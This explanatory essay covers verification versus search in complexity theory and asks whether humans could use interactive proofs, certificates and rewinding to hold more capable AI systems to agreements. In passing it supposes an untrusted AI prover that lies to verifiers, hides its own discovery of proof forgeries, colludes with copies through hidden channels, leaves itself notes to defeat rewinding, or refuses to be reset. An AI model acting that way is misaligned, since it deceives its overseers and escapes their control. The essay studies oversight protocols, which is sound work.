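# Checking is easier than finding: can humans use this to hold more capable AI to agreements?

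## What does it mean that checking is easier than finding, and how could that help a weaker party?

For many problems, checking a proposed answer takes far less work than finding one. Computer scientists have studied this difference for more than half a century in computational complexity theory, which measures how much time and memory problems require. The difference also interests researchers who ask how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. A tenant who could never build a boiler can still read a thermometer and withhold rent when the flat is cold. If people could check an AI system's conduct that easily and attach consequences to what they found, they might hold the system to an agreement even though it was better than them at almost everything else.

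### A puzzle with four switches

Take four switches, A, B, C and D, each of them on or off. A setting of all four counts as a solution only if it meets eight conditions:

1. A is on, or B is on, or C is on.
2. A is on, or C is off, or D is on.
3. B is on, or C is off, or D is off.
4. A is on, or B is off, or C is on.
5. B is off, or C is off, or D is off.
6. A is off, or B is on, or C is on.
7. A is off, or C is off, or D is on.
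8. B is off, or C is on, or D is on.

Someone with no better idea can try the settings in counting order, starting with every switch off, and drop each setting at the first condition it breaks. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the search goes like this:

| Setting (A B C D) | First condition broken | Checks so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0001 | 1 | 2 |
| 0010 | 2 | 4 |
| 0011 | 3 | 7 |
| 0100 | 4 | 11 |
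| 0101 | 4 | 15 |
| 0110 | 2 | 17 |
| 0111 | 5 | 22 |
| 1000 | 6 | 28 |
| 1001 | 6 | 34 |
| 1010 | 7 | 41 |
| 1011 | 3 | 44 |
| 1100 | 8 | 52 |
| 1101 | none | 60 |

The search succeeds at the fourteenth setting, after 60 checks of single conditions. Anyone given that setting can confirm it with 8 such checks.

At this size the saving hardly matters. But each added switch doubles the number of settings, while the list of conditions may grow by only a few lines. With 100 switches and 400 conditions, checking one setting takes 400 steps. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

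Computer scientists call puzzles of this form 3-SAT, and they have long known how to solve them without trying most of the settings. Until recently, many also assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed in the worst case must grow as 2 to the power *cn*, where *n* is the number of switches and *c* is some fixed positive number. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He called it safe to assume that the hypothesis was dead, though he had not verified the proof himself. The new algorithm's exponent grows roughly as *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of *n*, though *n* may have to be very large. With the hidden constant set to one and logarithms to base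 2, the exponent for a million switches is still about 97% of *n*. Finding a solution now takes less time in theory, but it still takes vastly longer than checking one.

### P, NP and certificates

Computer scientists make this observation exact with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose yes answers have certificates, which are short pieces of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Nothing passes the check when the true answer is no. The setting 1101 is a certificate for the claim that the eight conditions have a solution. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can decide the answer without a certificate. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it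 would yield one for every problem in NP.

The definition guarantees evidence only when the answer is yes. Adding a ninth condition to the puzzle (A is off, or B is off, or C is on) rules out the setting 1101 and leaves no solution. The same search now runs through all 16 settings and takes 73 checks, and no single setting can prove that there is no solution. The whole table would prove it, but its length doubles with every added switch. Nobody knows a form of evidence for "no solution exists" that stays short for every such puzzle.

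Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a case where the proof that a solution was the best possible came fourteen months after the solution itself. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the same data could confirm the length by adding up the distances, but ruling out a shorter tour was much harder. By June researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, 69 fewer than Helsgaun's. On 20 May 2004 they proved that no tour was shorter than his, and the full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one machine. In an agreement, a party that has to show it did something can likewise present evidence that is easy to check, but showing that it did nothing else is like proving that no shorter tour exists.

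Whether P and NP are the same class is still unknown, but most computer scientists believe that they differ (P ≠ NP). In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that they differ at 96%. It had dropped from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, then partly recovered when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In June 2026, Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that the field lacked even a viable approach. By late November, Aaronson felt that a proof was "not far" (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). But claimed proofs have a poor record. When a journal article claimed to settle the question, Allender and Williams replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025) that its argument rested on an unwarranted assumption about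 all possible algorithms.

Whether P equals NP matters less to the weaker party than one might expect. Checking a setting against 400 conditions takes 400 steps either way. If P equals NP, finding solutions would become easier for everyone, including the weaker party, and the check would work as before, though safeguards that rely on codes the stronger party cannot break could fail. If P ≠ NP, some problems with quick checks have no quick solutions, but this doesn't make any particular task checkable. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter on supervising AI, uses P ≠ NP to suggest that people might delegate alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) to AI models and check the results. The conjecture doesn't support that suggestion, because it leaves open whether alignment research, or compliance with a contract, has quick checks at all.

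### Provers and verifiers

Complexity theorists describe handing over a certificate as an interaction between two parties. The prover makes a claim and supplies evidence for it. The verifier, which has fewer resources, decides whether to accept the claim. Here the prover is usually a more capable, untrusted AI system, and the verifier is humans and the tools they trust.

A prover offers evidence *w* for a claim *x*, and a checking procedure *V* accepts or rejects it. *V* is complete if every true *x* has some *w* that *V* accepts, so an honest prover that has found *w* can get its claim through. *V* is sound if it rejects every *w* offered for a false *x*. Some procedures use chance, and for these soundness allows a false claim to pass with a small stated probability. Both properties are necessary, because a procedure that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete,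 but neither can distinguish true claims from false ones.

In the puzzle, *x* is the claim that the conditions have a solution, and *w* is a setting. With the ninth condition added, the claim is false and all 16 possible settings fail. A prover a million times more capable than the verifier still has only those 16 to choose from. Where soundness holds in this form, being cleverer does not help a liar, which is why the idea attracts people who worry about dealing with a much more capable party. Interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover using random choices, extend this protection to many claims with no known short certificate, but with a small chance of error.

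### The argument in five premises

A claim about switches is a long way from a promise about conduct. Suppose that an AI system runs a city's water supply. It undertakes to keep the chlorine level in every district within fixed limits, and in return the city supplies it with computing power that it wants for other purposes. Could such an agreement hold if the city never came close to matching the system's abilities? The argument that it could has five premises:

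1. The two sides can state the terms so that keeping or breaking them leaves evidence.
2. Humans can afford to check that evidence.
3. The stronger party cannot make false evidence pass, except rarely.
4. A detected breach costs that party more than it gains.
5. All this stays true while the capability gap persists.

The conclusion is that the agreement is stable, meaning the stronger party never does better by breaking it, even if humans never catch up. For the water supply, the premises are roughly as follows. Chlorine leaves a trace that meters record, and a clerk can compare the readings with the limits. The system has almost no way to falsify the readings. Losing its computing power would hurt it more than skimping on treatment would save. The last premise is that all of this will still be true in fifty years.

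A little arithmetic shows how the pieces fit. Let *d* be the probability that a breach comes to light, *g* what the stronger party gains by it, and *L* what that party loses if the humans detect it. If it keeps the gain either way, a breach is a bad bargain whenever

*d* × *L* > *g*.

Premises 1 to 3 are meant to make *d* high, and premise 4 makes *L* larger than *g*. *L* must exceed *g* by enough to make up for the breaches that go undetected. When *d* is 0.99, the break-even loss is about 1% larger than the gain, and when *d* is 0.5, the loss has to be more than twice the gain. If *L* is zero, even perfect detection deters nothing. The inequality has no term for the difference in intelligence between the parties, but that difference could affect all three quantities. A more capable system may hide breaches better, profit more from them, or depend less on what the humans can withdraw. Premise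 5 is that these effects are never large enough to reverse the inequality.

There are three separate questions: whether humans can detect a breach, whether detection has consequences, and whether both will last. Succeeding at one does not guarantee the others. For example, a tenant with a thermometer can show that the heating is inadequate, but threatening to withhold rent won't work if the landlord no longer needs it.

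### What a permanent gap would mean

The capability gap is the difference in problem-solving ability between humans with their trusted tools and the most capable AI systems. The definition includes tools because they change what a verifier can do. In an afternoon, a person can check a few hundred conditions with a pencil or billions with a simple program. A tool that the untrusted system controls does not count on the human side.

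The gap in ability between AI systems and their human verifiers could be permanent in two ways. Technology could reach a point where it can advance no further, so AI systems stop improving and the gap, however large, stays the same. Or the gap could keep widening because AI systems go on improving while people and their trusted tools improve more slowly or not at all. Premise 5 requires the other four premises to hold against one fixed level of AI ability if the gap stays the same, and against every future level if it keeps widening.

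The puzzle roughly illustrates the second case. Imagine that the largest instance an AI system can solve starts at 1,000 switches with 4,000 conditions and doubles in size every year. After twenty years, a certificate for the largest instance must be checked against about 4.2 billion conditions. A computer can do that quickly, but a person working by hand could not, so the humans must trust a tool to do all of their checking. An agreement could avoid this growth if its terms stayed the same size while the system's abilities grew.

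In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, drew a chart on which AI progress brings harder tasks within reach. He observed that the difficulty of tasks humans can reliably evaluate "doesn't scale with AI progress", and he expected training on human feedback to start failing where the two lines cross. His remedy was to have AI systems help with the evaluation.

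### The intuition in Leike's words

Leike is also the best-known defender of the idea that gives the five premises their appeal. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) wrote that "evaluation is easier than generation" and called this "a very general property that holds across many domains". His examples start with NP and then move beyond mathematics. Football spectators can tell who is winning although they could never play at that level. People who could not design a smartphone can choose between two of them. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes; otherwise, firms would promote and fire at random. He also found support in a market that works badly, where buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test what is in the bottle without laboratory equipment and poor products flood the shops.

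Leike's most quantitative case is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Leike found that figure "incredibly high", but it looks less impressive given that two committees each accepting about a quarter of submissions at random would agree on about 62% of them. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Still, the reviews carry information, and they take roughly an eightieth as long as the work they check.

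The talk also describes how an AI assistant can help a human check another model's work. If a language model writes a large program, a human reader will miss bugs in it. If a second model points to a line and names an input that makes the program fail, the reader can try that input. Such a report works much like a certificate, because it lets someone who would never have found the bug alone easily confirm that it exists. It doesn't help confirm that the program has no bugs left, and Leike conceded that the human and the assistant together might not find every problem.

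Leike did not think the principle was universal. In a passage from an earlier essay, which Buteau reproduces in *lessons from jan leike*, he wrote only that evaluation is "often" easier. The 2022 essay lists exceptions: writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some scrambled data hides one. The essay also warns that inputs built to deceive "may be a lot harder to evaluate". Other researchers dispute how far the principle applies even among honest parties.

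Leike was also arguing for something narrower than a lasting agreement. He wanted people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, and to discard any work they could not rigorously evaluate. The humans in that plan train the system and decide what to do with its work, so he did not need a premise about what the system would lose by breaching an agreement. His proposed method, recursive reward modelling, uses AI assistants to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. He expected it to stop scaling at some point, but he only needed it to last long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, whereas an agreement under a permanent capability gap would have to hold indefinitely.

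## How can a weak checker catch a far stronger party that lies?

Nobody knows a short certificate for the claim that a puzzle has no solution, so a prover can't simply hand over its evidence. It may still convince a verifier that asks it questions it cannot predict. Two papers introduced such interactive proofs in 1985, one by László Babai and the other, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) compared an NP certificate to a proof "written down in a book", whose author must answer every possible question in advance, and an interactive proof to one "explained in class", where the listeners can interrupt.

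Their definition gives the prover unlimited computing power. The verifier gets polynomial time and random coin tosses. Completeness and soundness may each fail with only a tiny probability, and soundness must hold against every possible prover. The verifier has to trust only its own coin tosses, so it doesn't need to trust the prover or know how the prover works.

### Hiding a coin toss from the prover

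The first example in the 1985 paper is about the remainders of square numbers. For example, if a number shares no factor with 15, its square leaves remainder 1 or 4 when divided by 15. Suppose the prover claims that no square leaves remainder 2. The verifier secretly picks one of these numbers, say 7, and tosses a coin. On heads it sends the remainder of 7², which is 4. On tails it doubles the square first and sends the remainder of that, which is 8. Since the squares always give 1 or 4 and the doubled squares always give 2 or 8, the prover can name the toss every time.

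Now suppose the prover falsely makes the same claim about remainder 4. The verifier sends either a square or four times a square. Either is equally likely to leave remainder 1 or 4, so the prover can only guess how the coin fell.

The prime factors of the divisor already serve as a certificate for that claim, because anyone who knows them can test for squares directly. A better-known protocol handles a claim with no known short certificate, that two graphs are not isomorphic. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Such a renumbering is a certificate that the graphs are isomorphic, and it is quick to check. Trying every renumbering would show that they are not, but there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ to try for graphs of only twenty points.

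Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave an interactive proof for this claim. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier tosses a coin, out of the prover's sight, to pick one of the two graphs.
2. It renumbers the points of that graph at random and sends the result.
3. The prover says which graph the verifier started from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

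Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and two lines meet at every point. The hexagon stays a single loop no matter how the verifier renumbers its points, so an honest prover always answers correctly.

Now suppose the claim is false because both graphs are hexagons, with their points numbered in different orders. There are 720 ways to renumber six points. Applying them all to either graph produces the same 60 numbered hexagons, 12 times each. The verifier's message is therefore equally likely whichever graph it picked, so the prover is right half the time. The chance of guessing right 40 times in a row is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Greater intelligence doesn't improve those odds, because the message contains no information about the coin toss.

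The protocol fails if the prover can see the coin. In Babai's version of interactive proofs, which he called Arthur–Merlin games, the prover (Merlin) sees every toss the verifier (Arthur) makes, but only when the verifier sends it, and by then the prover's earlier answers are fixed. The journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) reports that Goldwasser and Michael Sipser had shown that every claim with a secret-coin proof also has one with visible coins. This disproved what Goldwasser and her co-authors had believed in 1985, that secret tosses made it possible to prove strictly more.

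A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Goldreich and colleagues showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. A party could therefore show that it had met certain terms of an agreement without revealing its secrets.

### Checking a sum one variable at a time

The graph protocol is designed for one problem. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990, works for a much larger family of claims, including the claim that a switch puzzle has no solution.

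Take a puzzle with three switches, *x*, *y* and *z*, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two conditions:

1. *x* is on, or *y* is on.
2. *y* is off, or *z* is on.

Four of the eight settings satisfy both. To prove this number, the prover and verifier first turn the conditions into arithmetic. The expression *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when condition 1 holds and 0 when it fails, and 1 − *y* + *yz* does the same for condition 2. Their product,

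*g*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *y* + *yz*),

is 1 for a solution and 0 for any other setting. Adding up *g* over all eight settings counts the solutions.

The formula also has values when *x*, *y* and *z* are neither 0 nor 1, and the protocol depends on these values. To keep the numbers small, both parties replace every result with its remainder after division by 17, leaving only the numbers 0 to 16. This system is called a finite field. Because 17 is prime, two different polynomials whose highest power is *d* can agree at no more than *d* of the 17 numbers.

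An honest run of the protocol looks like this:

1. The prover claims a total of 4. It leaves *x* open, adds up *g* over the four settings of *y* and *z*, and sends the result, 2*x* + 1. The verifier puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 1 + 3 = 4, as claimed. It then draws a random number, 5, for *x*. The polynomial's value there is 11, so the prover must now show that *g*(5, *y*, *z*) adds up to 11 over the settings of *y* and *z*.
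2. The prover leaves *y* open, adds up over *z*, and sends 4*y*² + 4*y* + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, which add up to 11. The verifier draws 3 for *y*, where the value is 7.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, 3, *z*), which is 13*z* + 14. Its values at 0 and 1 are 14 and 10. They add up to 24, which leaves 7. The verifier draws 6 for *z*, and the value is again 7.
4. The verifier works out *g*(5, 3, 6) from the formula, without help. The first bracket is 10, the second is 16, and their product, 160, leaves 7. The values match, so the verifier accepts.

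Now suppose the prover claims five solutions. The honest first message, 2*x* + 1, won't do, since its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The prover has to send some other polynomial. With the same random numbers, the run might go as follows:

| Round | Prover sends | Honest message | Sum of values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Prover's value there | True value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3*x* + 1 | 2*x* + 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 | 16 | 11 |
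| 2 | 6*y*² + 9*y* + 9 | 4*y*² + 4*y* + 10 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 15*z* + 12 | 13*z* + 14 | 12 + 10, which leaves 5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

Every sum matches what the verifier expects until the verifier computes *g*(5, 3, 6) itself. It gets 7, but the prover's last polynomial gives 0, so the verifier rejects.

The prover could only have escaped by luck. Its first polynomial agrees with the honest one only at *x* = 0. If the verifier had drawn 0, the prover's next claim would have been true, and it could have been honest from then on. After any other draw, the next claim is false and the prover has to lie again. Its message in round 2 agrees with the honest one only at 2 and 4, and its message in round 3 only at 1. Its overall chance of escape is about 22%, and no lying prover can do better, because the polynomials' degrees don't allow more points of agreement.

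In general, a lie escapes with probability at most

(number of variables × degree) / field size,

where the degree is the highest power of any single variable. Here that is 3 × 2 / 17, or about 35%, which is a little generous to the liar because only *y* appears squared. A larger prime makes the bound much smaller and the arithmetic only slightly slower. With 101 in place of 17 it is about 6%. With 2⁶¹ − 1, a prime that suits ordinary computers, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

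For a puzzle with 100 switches and 400 conditions, claiming that there is no solution means claiming that the total is 0. Computing the total directly would require adding up 2¹⁰⁰ settings. In the protocol, the verifier receives 100 polynomials of degree at most 400, tests each one at three points and computes a single value of *g*, which a laptop can do in well under a second. If both sides do their arithmetic modulo the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, no nonzero count can leave remainder 0, and the probability that a false claim passes is at most about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁴.

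### What one prover can prove

Adi Shamir soon extended the method as far as it can go. He proved that the problems whose yes answers have interactive proofs (the class IP) are exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (the class PSPACE). This result is written IP = PSPACE.

PSPACE contains many questions about who wins a game of bounded length. Suppose a program claims that the first player can force a win within 100 moves in some board game. The full strategy would need a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent might try, which is far more than anyone could store. Losing to the program doesn't prove the claim either, because a better opponent might have won. But the claim has a regular form: there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on. Shamir's method turns "there is" into a sum and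 "for every" into a product, then checks the resulting expression one variable at a time, with additional steps to keep its degree from growing too large. This lets a verifier that plays badly confirm that the strategy beats every possible opponent. The opposite of any question in PSPACE is also in PSPACE, so a prover can also show that no winning strategy exists.

The theorem also means that a single prover, however capable, can't convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything outside PSPACE. This follows from a result by Paul Feldman, cited in the 1989 paper, that a prover with polynomial memory can do everything an unlimited one can do in these protocols.

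### Keeping the honest prover's work feasible

In the 100-switch example, an honest prover that added up the terms one by one would need around 10³⁰ additions before sending its first message. The original definition allows this because it places no limit on the prover's computing power. Real AI systems do have limits, and a system that cannot carry out the computation for a proof cannot get its claim accepted, even if the claim is true.

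Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed this problem in 2008 with what researchers now call doubly-efficient proofs. They treated a computation as a circuit, a stack of layers in which each simple operation uses results from the layer below. The prover runs the circuit and announces the output. A version of sum-check then reduces the claim about the top layer to a claim about the value, at a random point, of a polynomial that encodes the layer below. The prover and verifier repeat this step down the layers until they reach the input, which the verifier reads for itself.

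The honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit, while the verifier's work grows mainly with the length of the input and the number of layers. The verifier therefore saves much work if a billion operations fit into a thousand layers, but little on a long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. The verifier also needs a short description of the circuit, because reading a billion operations would use up most of the saving. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier instead reads the circuit once and reuses what it has stored for every later input.

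Doubly-efficient proofs cover fewer problems than IP = PSPACE does, because they are limited to computations that the prover could actually carry out. The honest prover can efficiently show that it ran a given program correctly on given data, but it gets no new way to establish that an enormous puzzle has no solution.

### Soundness that holds against any prover

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. Statistical soundness protects the verifier even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. Computational soundness protects it only against provers that run in polynomial time, and usually rests on the assumption that certain problems are too hard for such provers to solve.

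The graph protocol, sum-check and the layered proofs all have statistical soundness. Their error bounds come from counting things such as the 60 hexagons that arise equally often from either graph, or the points, at most two, where a false polynomial meets a true one. The prover's speed and intelligence don't affect these bounds, so an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ today will be the same against any AI system that anyone ever builds. A prover that made a million false claims a day would be caught on the first day, and would need about 3,000 years on average to get one past the verifier. In the argument about agreements, the fact that these bounds don't depend on the prover's ability is the best support for the premise that the stronger party cannot make false evidence pass.

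Most proof systems in commercial use, notably in blockchains, offer computational soundness and are called SNARGs (succinct non-interactive arguments). The prover generates the questions itself, instead of receiving them from a live verifier, by applying a hash function, which scrambles data into a short, random-looking string, to its own messages. It can therefore retry in private until it gets questions that suit its lie. If each attempt had a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success, a machine making a billion attempts a second would need about 18 minutes on average. For this reason, as Guan and colleagues explain, a current SNARG called Flock is designed to require 2¹²⁸ units of work for a successful cheat, while an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is enough when the verifier observes every attempt. The same machine would need about 10²² years to make 2¹²⁸ attempts, unless it found a shortcut.

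In 2026 AI systems found several shortcuts in related areas of cryptography:

- In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme.
- In late November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind two American encryption and signature standards. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the company now has less long-term confidence in the family of problems on which both standards rely.
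- Guan and colleagues also point to an October preprint that builds on the reported refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. It gives a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a problem on whose difficulty some SNARGs depend. The results behind it were still under review.

None of this breaks a system in current use. HAWK was a candidate. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reported that, according to a review group of 21 researchers, the new attack on the standards would take a "galactic" number of quantum operations, one with at least 302 digits, though the group expected improvements. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* noted that the refutation does not directly break existing encryption.

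Computational soundness also has an advantage over encryption. An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message and break it decades later, but a proof's soundness has to hold only when the verifier checks it. Humans could move to a new scheme whenever an old one looked weak, but they would have to learn of the weakness in time. Anthropic published what its models found, whereas an untrusted prover that discovered a way to forge proofs would have good reason to hide it. As the capability gap widens, people who rely on computational soundness have to assume that a much more capable party has not yet found such a way.

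### Two provers that cannot talk to each other

A detective who questions two suspects in separate rooms can catch lies that would hold up if the suspects heard each other's answers. Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson brought the idea into complexity theory in 1988.

Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another. Two provers falsely claim that three colours are enough to colour these countries so that no neighbours match. The verifier picks one of the six borders at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the two countries that share it. It then asks the second prover for the colour of one of those two countries, also picked at random. It rejects the claim if the first prover's two colours match, or if the provers give different colours for the same country.

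If the provers can talk, they pass every time. For France and Germany, the first says red and blue, and the second repeats whichever colour applies. If they can't talk, the second prover must choose a colour for each country without knowing which border the verifier picked. With four countries and three colours, at least two countries must share a colour. The verifier picks the border between them with probability at least 1/6. The first prover has to name two different colours there, so it contradicts the second on at least one of the two countries, and the verifier asks the second prover about that country half the time. The verifier therefore catches the lie with probability at least 1/12 per round, and after about 320 rounds the provers' chance of escaping is below one in a trillion.

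On an enormous map with a single bad border, this test would almost never check that border. Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991) solved this by having the provers answer questions about a polynomial that encodes the whole colouring, so that a single flaw shows up in most of the places the verifier might look. They proved that MIP = NEXP, where MIP is the class of problems with multi-prover interactive proofs and NEXP contains problems whose certificates may be exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the difference between one prover and two to protocols in which neural networks act as both provers and verifier. The verifier can check problems in PSPACE with one prover and in NEXP with two.

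Using several provers lets a checker verify more than it could with one, but only if the provers are kept apart. We don't yet know whether anyone can do that in practice with AI systems that might be copies of each other or might find a hidden channel.

Guan and colleagues propose getting a similar effect from one prover by rewinding it. If the verifier controls the machine on which an AI model runs, it can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model cannot fit its second answer to the first, because it has no memory of the first. The method has statistical soundness and needs no cryptography. To test it, the researchers replaced the cryptographic parts of Flock's proof system with rewinding. The resulting prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's. On the largest task, it took 10.6 seconds with an error below 2⁻⁴², while Flock's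 took 19.8 seconds. Some of the speedup came from the lower security target that live checking allows. The experiment also treated saving and restoring the prover as taking no time, whereas each restoration of a real AI model means copying its state.

Rewinding fails if the model can leave itself notes in storage that the verifier does not restore. It also requires considerable power over the other party. A laboratory that trains a model can reset it at will, but an AI system that runs on its own machines and bargains with humans as a separate party might not agree to be reset.

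### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results require a claim with an exact mathematical meaning. As Chen and colleagues point out, the classical theorems assume a well-defined computation, such as a program that the verifier could in principle follow step by step. They can therefore be applied to "this program outputs 12 on this input" but not to "this contract is fair." Proofs with steps that depend on human judgement need different methods.

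The verifier must also be able to read the input for itself. At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates *g* from its own copy of the formula, and at the end of a layered proof, it checks the final claim against its own copy of the data. Suppose the AI system that runs a city's water supply proves that the average chlorine level in a year's readings was within the agreed limits. The city can rely on that proof if it collected the readings itself, but not if the system supplied them, because the proof would be equally valid for made-up numbers.

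The verifier's random choices must stay secret throughout the graph protocol. In sum-check, the prover may see each random number after sending the polynomial for that round, but must not be able to predict it. If the lying prover had known that the first draw would be 5, it could have sent the constant 11 as its first message. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 22, which leaves 5, as it claimed. The constant also agrees with the honest polynomial at *x* = 5, so the prover could have told the truth in every later round and passed. This is a practical danger because most computers produce "random" numbers with an algorithm whose output only looks unpredictable. A verifier that relies on one has unknowingly exchanged statistical soundness for computational soundness. Physical sources, such as electronic noise or dice, avoid the problem if the prover can't observe or tamper with them.

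Finally, the verifier has to follow its instructions exactly. In the failed attempt to claim five solutions, all three sums came out right, and only the last calculation exposed the lie. A verifier that skipped it would have accepted the claim. The error bounds cover only unlucky draws. If a bug makes the checking program accept a false claim once in ten thousand runs, the real error is one in ten thousand, even if the theorem's bound is one in a trillion. A prover that knows about the bug may be able to trigger it every time. People can't carry out thousands of rounds of modular arithmetic by hand, so they need a program to do it, and they have to get that program from someone other than the prover.

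## What do the AI-found proofs of 2026 show about checking and finding?

People can already check mathematical proofs with a program that came from someone other than the prover. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a claim about the distribution of the prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than as a traditional paper. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified that the proof was correct.

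Finding the proof took much longer than checking it. Mathematicians had searched for 167 years, and even with Claude the search took about six weeks, judging by a timeline in Alpöge's announcement. The timeline, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes on his blog thezvi, runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to a more general theorem on 16 November.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in its language. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that computer programs work as intended, and mathematicians later adopted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small section of Lean's code, the kernel, does the checking.

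A one-line theorem shows what the kernel does. The claim is that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true:

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Everything before `:=` is the statement. Given two propositions, *p* and *q*, and a proof *h* of "*p* and *q*", the theorem is that "*q* and *p*" holds. The proof comes after `:=`. It combines the second half of *h*, which proves *q*, with the first half, which proves *p*, in that order. The kernel accepts this because one of its rules is that a proof of *q* followed by a proof of *p* makes a proof of "*q* and *p*". It would reject the theorem if the proof were `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, because that has a proof of *p* where the rule requires a proof of *q*.

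Longer proofs consist of many steps like this one, and any theorem the kernel has accepted can serve as a step in later proofs. The kernel applies only a short, fixed list of rules. The programs that search for proofs can be as complicated as their makers like. They can also be unreliable or dishonest, because nothing they produce counts until the kernel accepts it.

A Lean proof is therefore a certificate, and the kernel is the checking procedure *V*. The kernel makes no random choices, so a false theorem can't pass by chance. It could pass only if the kernel or the computer running it had a fault, or if Lean's rules contradicted one another. But unlike the verifier in the sum-check protocol, the kernel has to read the whole proof. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 17 million lines, working 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 24 years.

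The PCP theorem, a result in complexity theory, shows that anyone who has a proof can rewrite it so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols will probably catch a false claim. In September a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) commented that Lean had made this theorem obsolete, at least for proofs. That is fair as long as computers can read the longest proofs in about a day. If AI systems start to produce proofs a million times longer, checkers may need to sample them.

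### What the checkers certified

The certification was a joint statement issued on 21 November by the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib, Lean's library of definitions and theorems. In the statement, which Mint (2026) quotes at length, they expressed "full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct" and certified the wording of the theorem as well as the proof.

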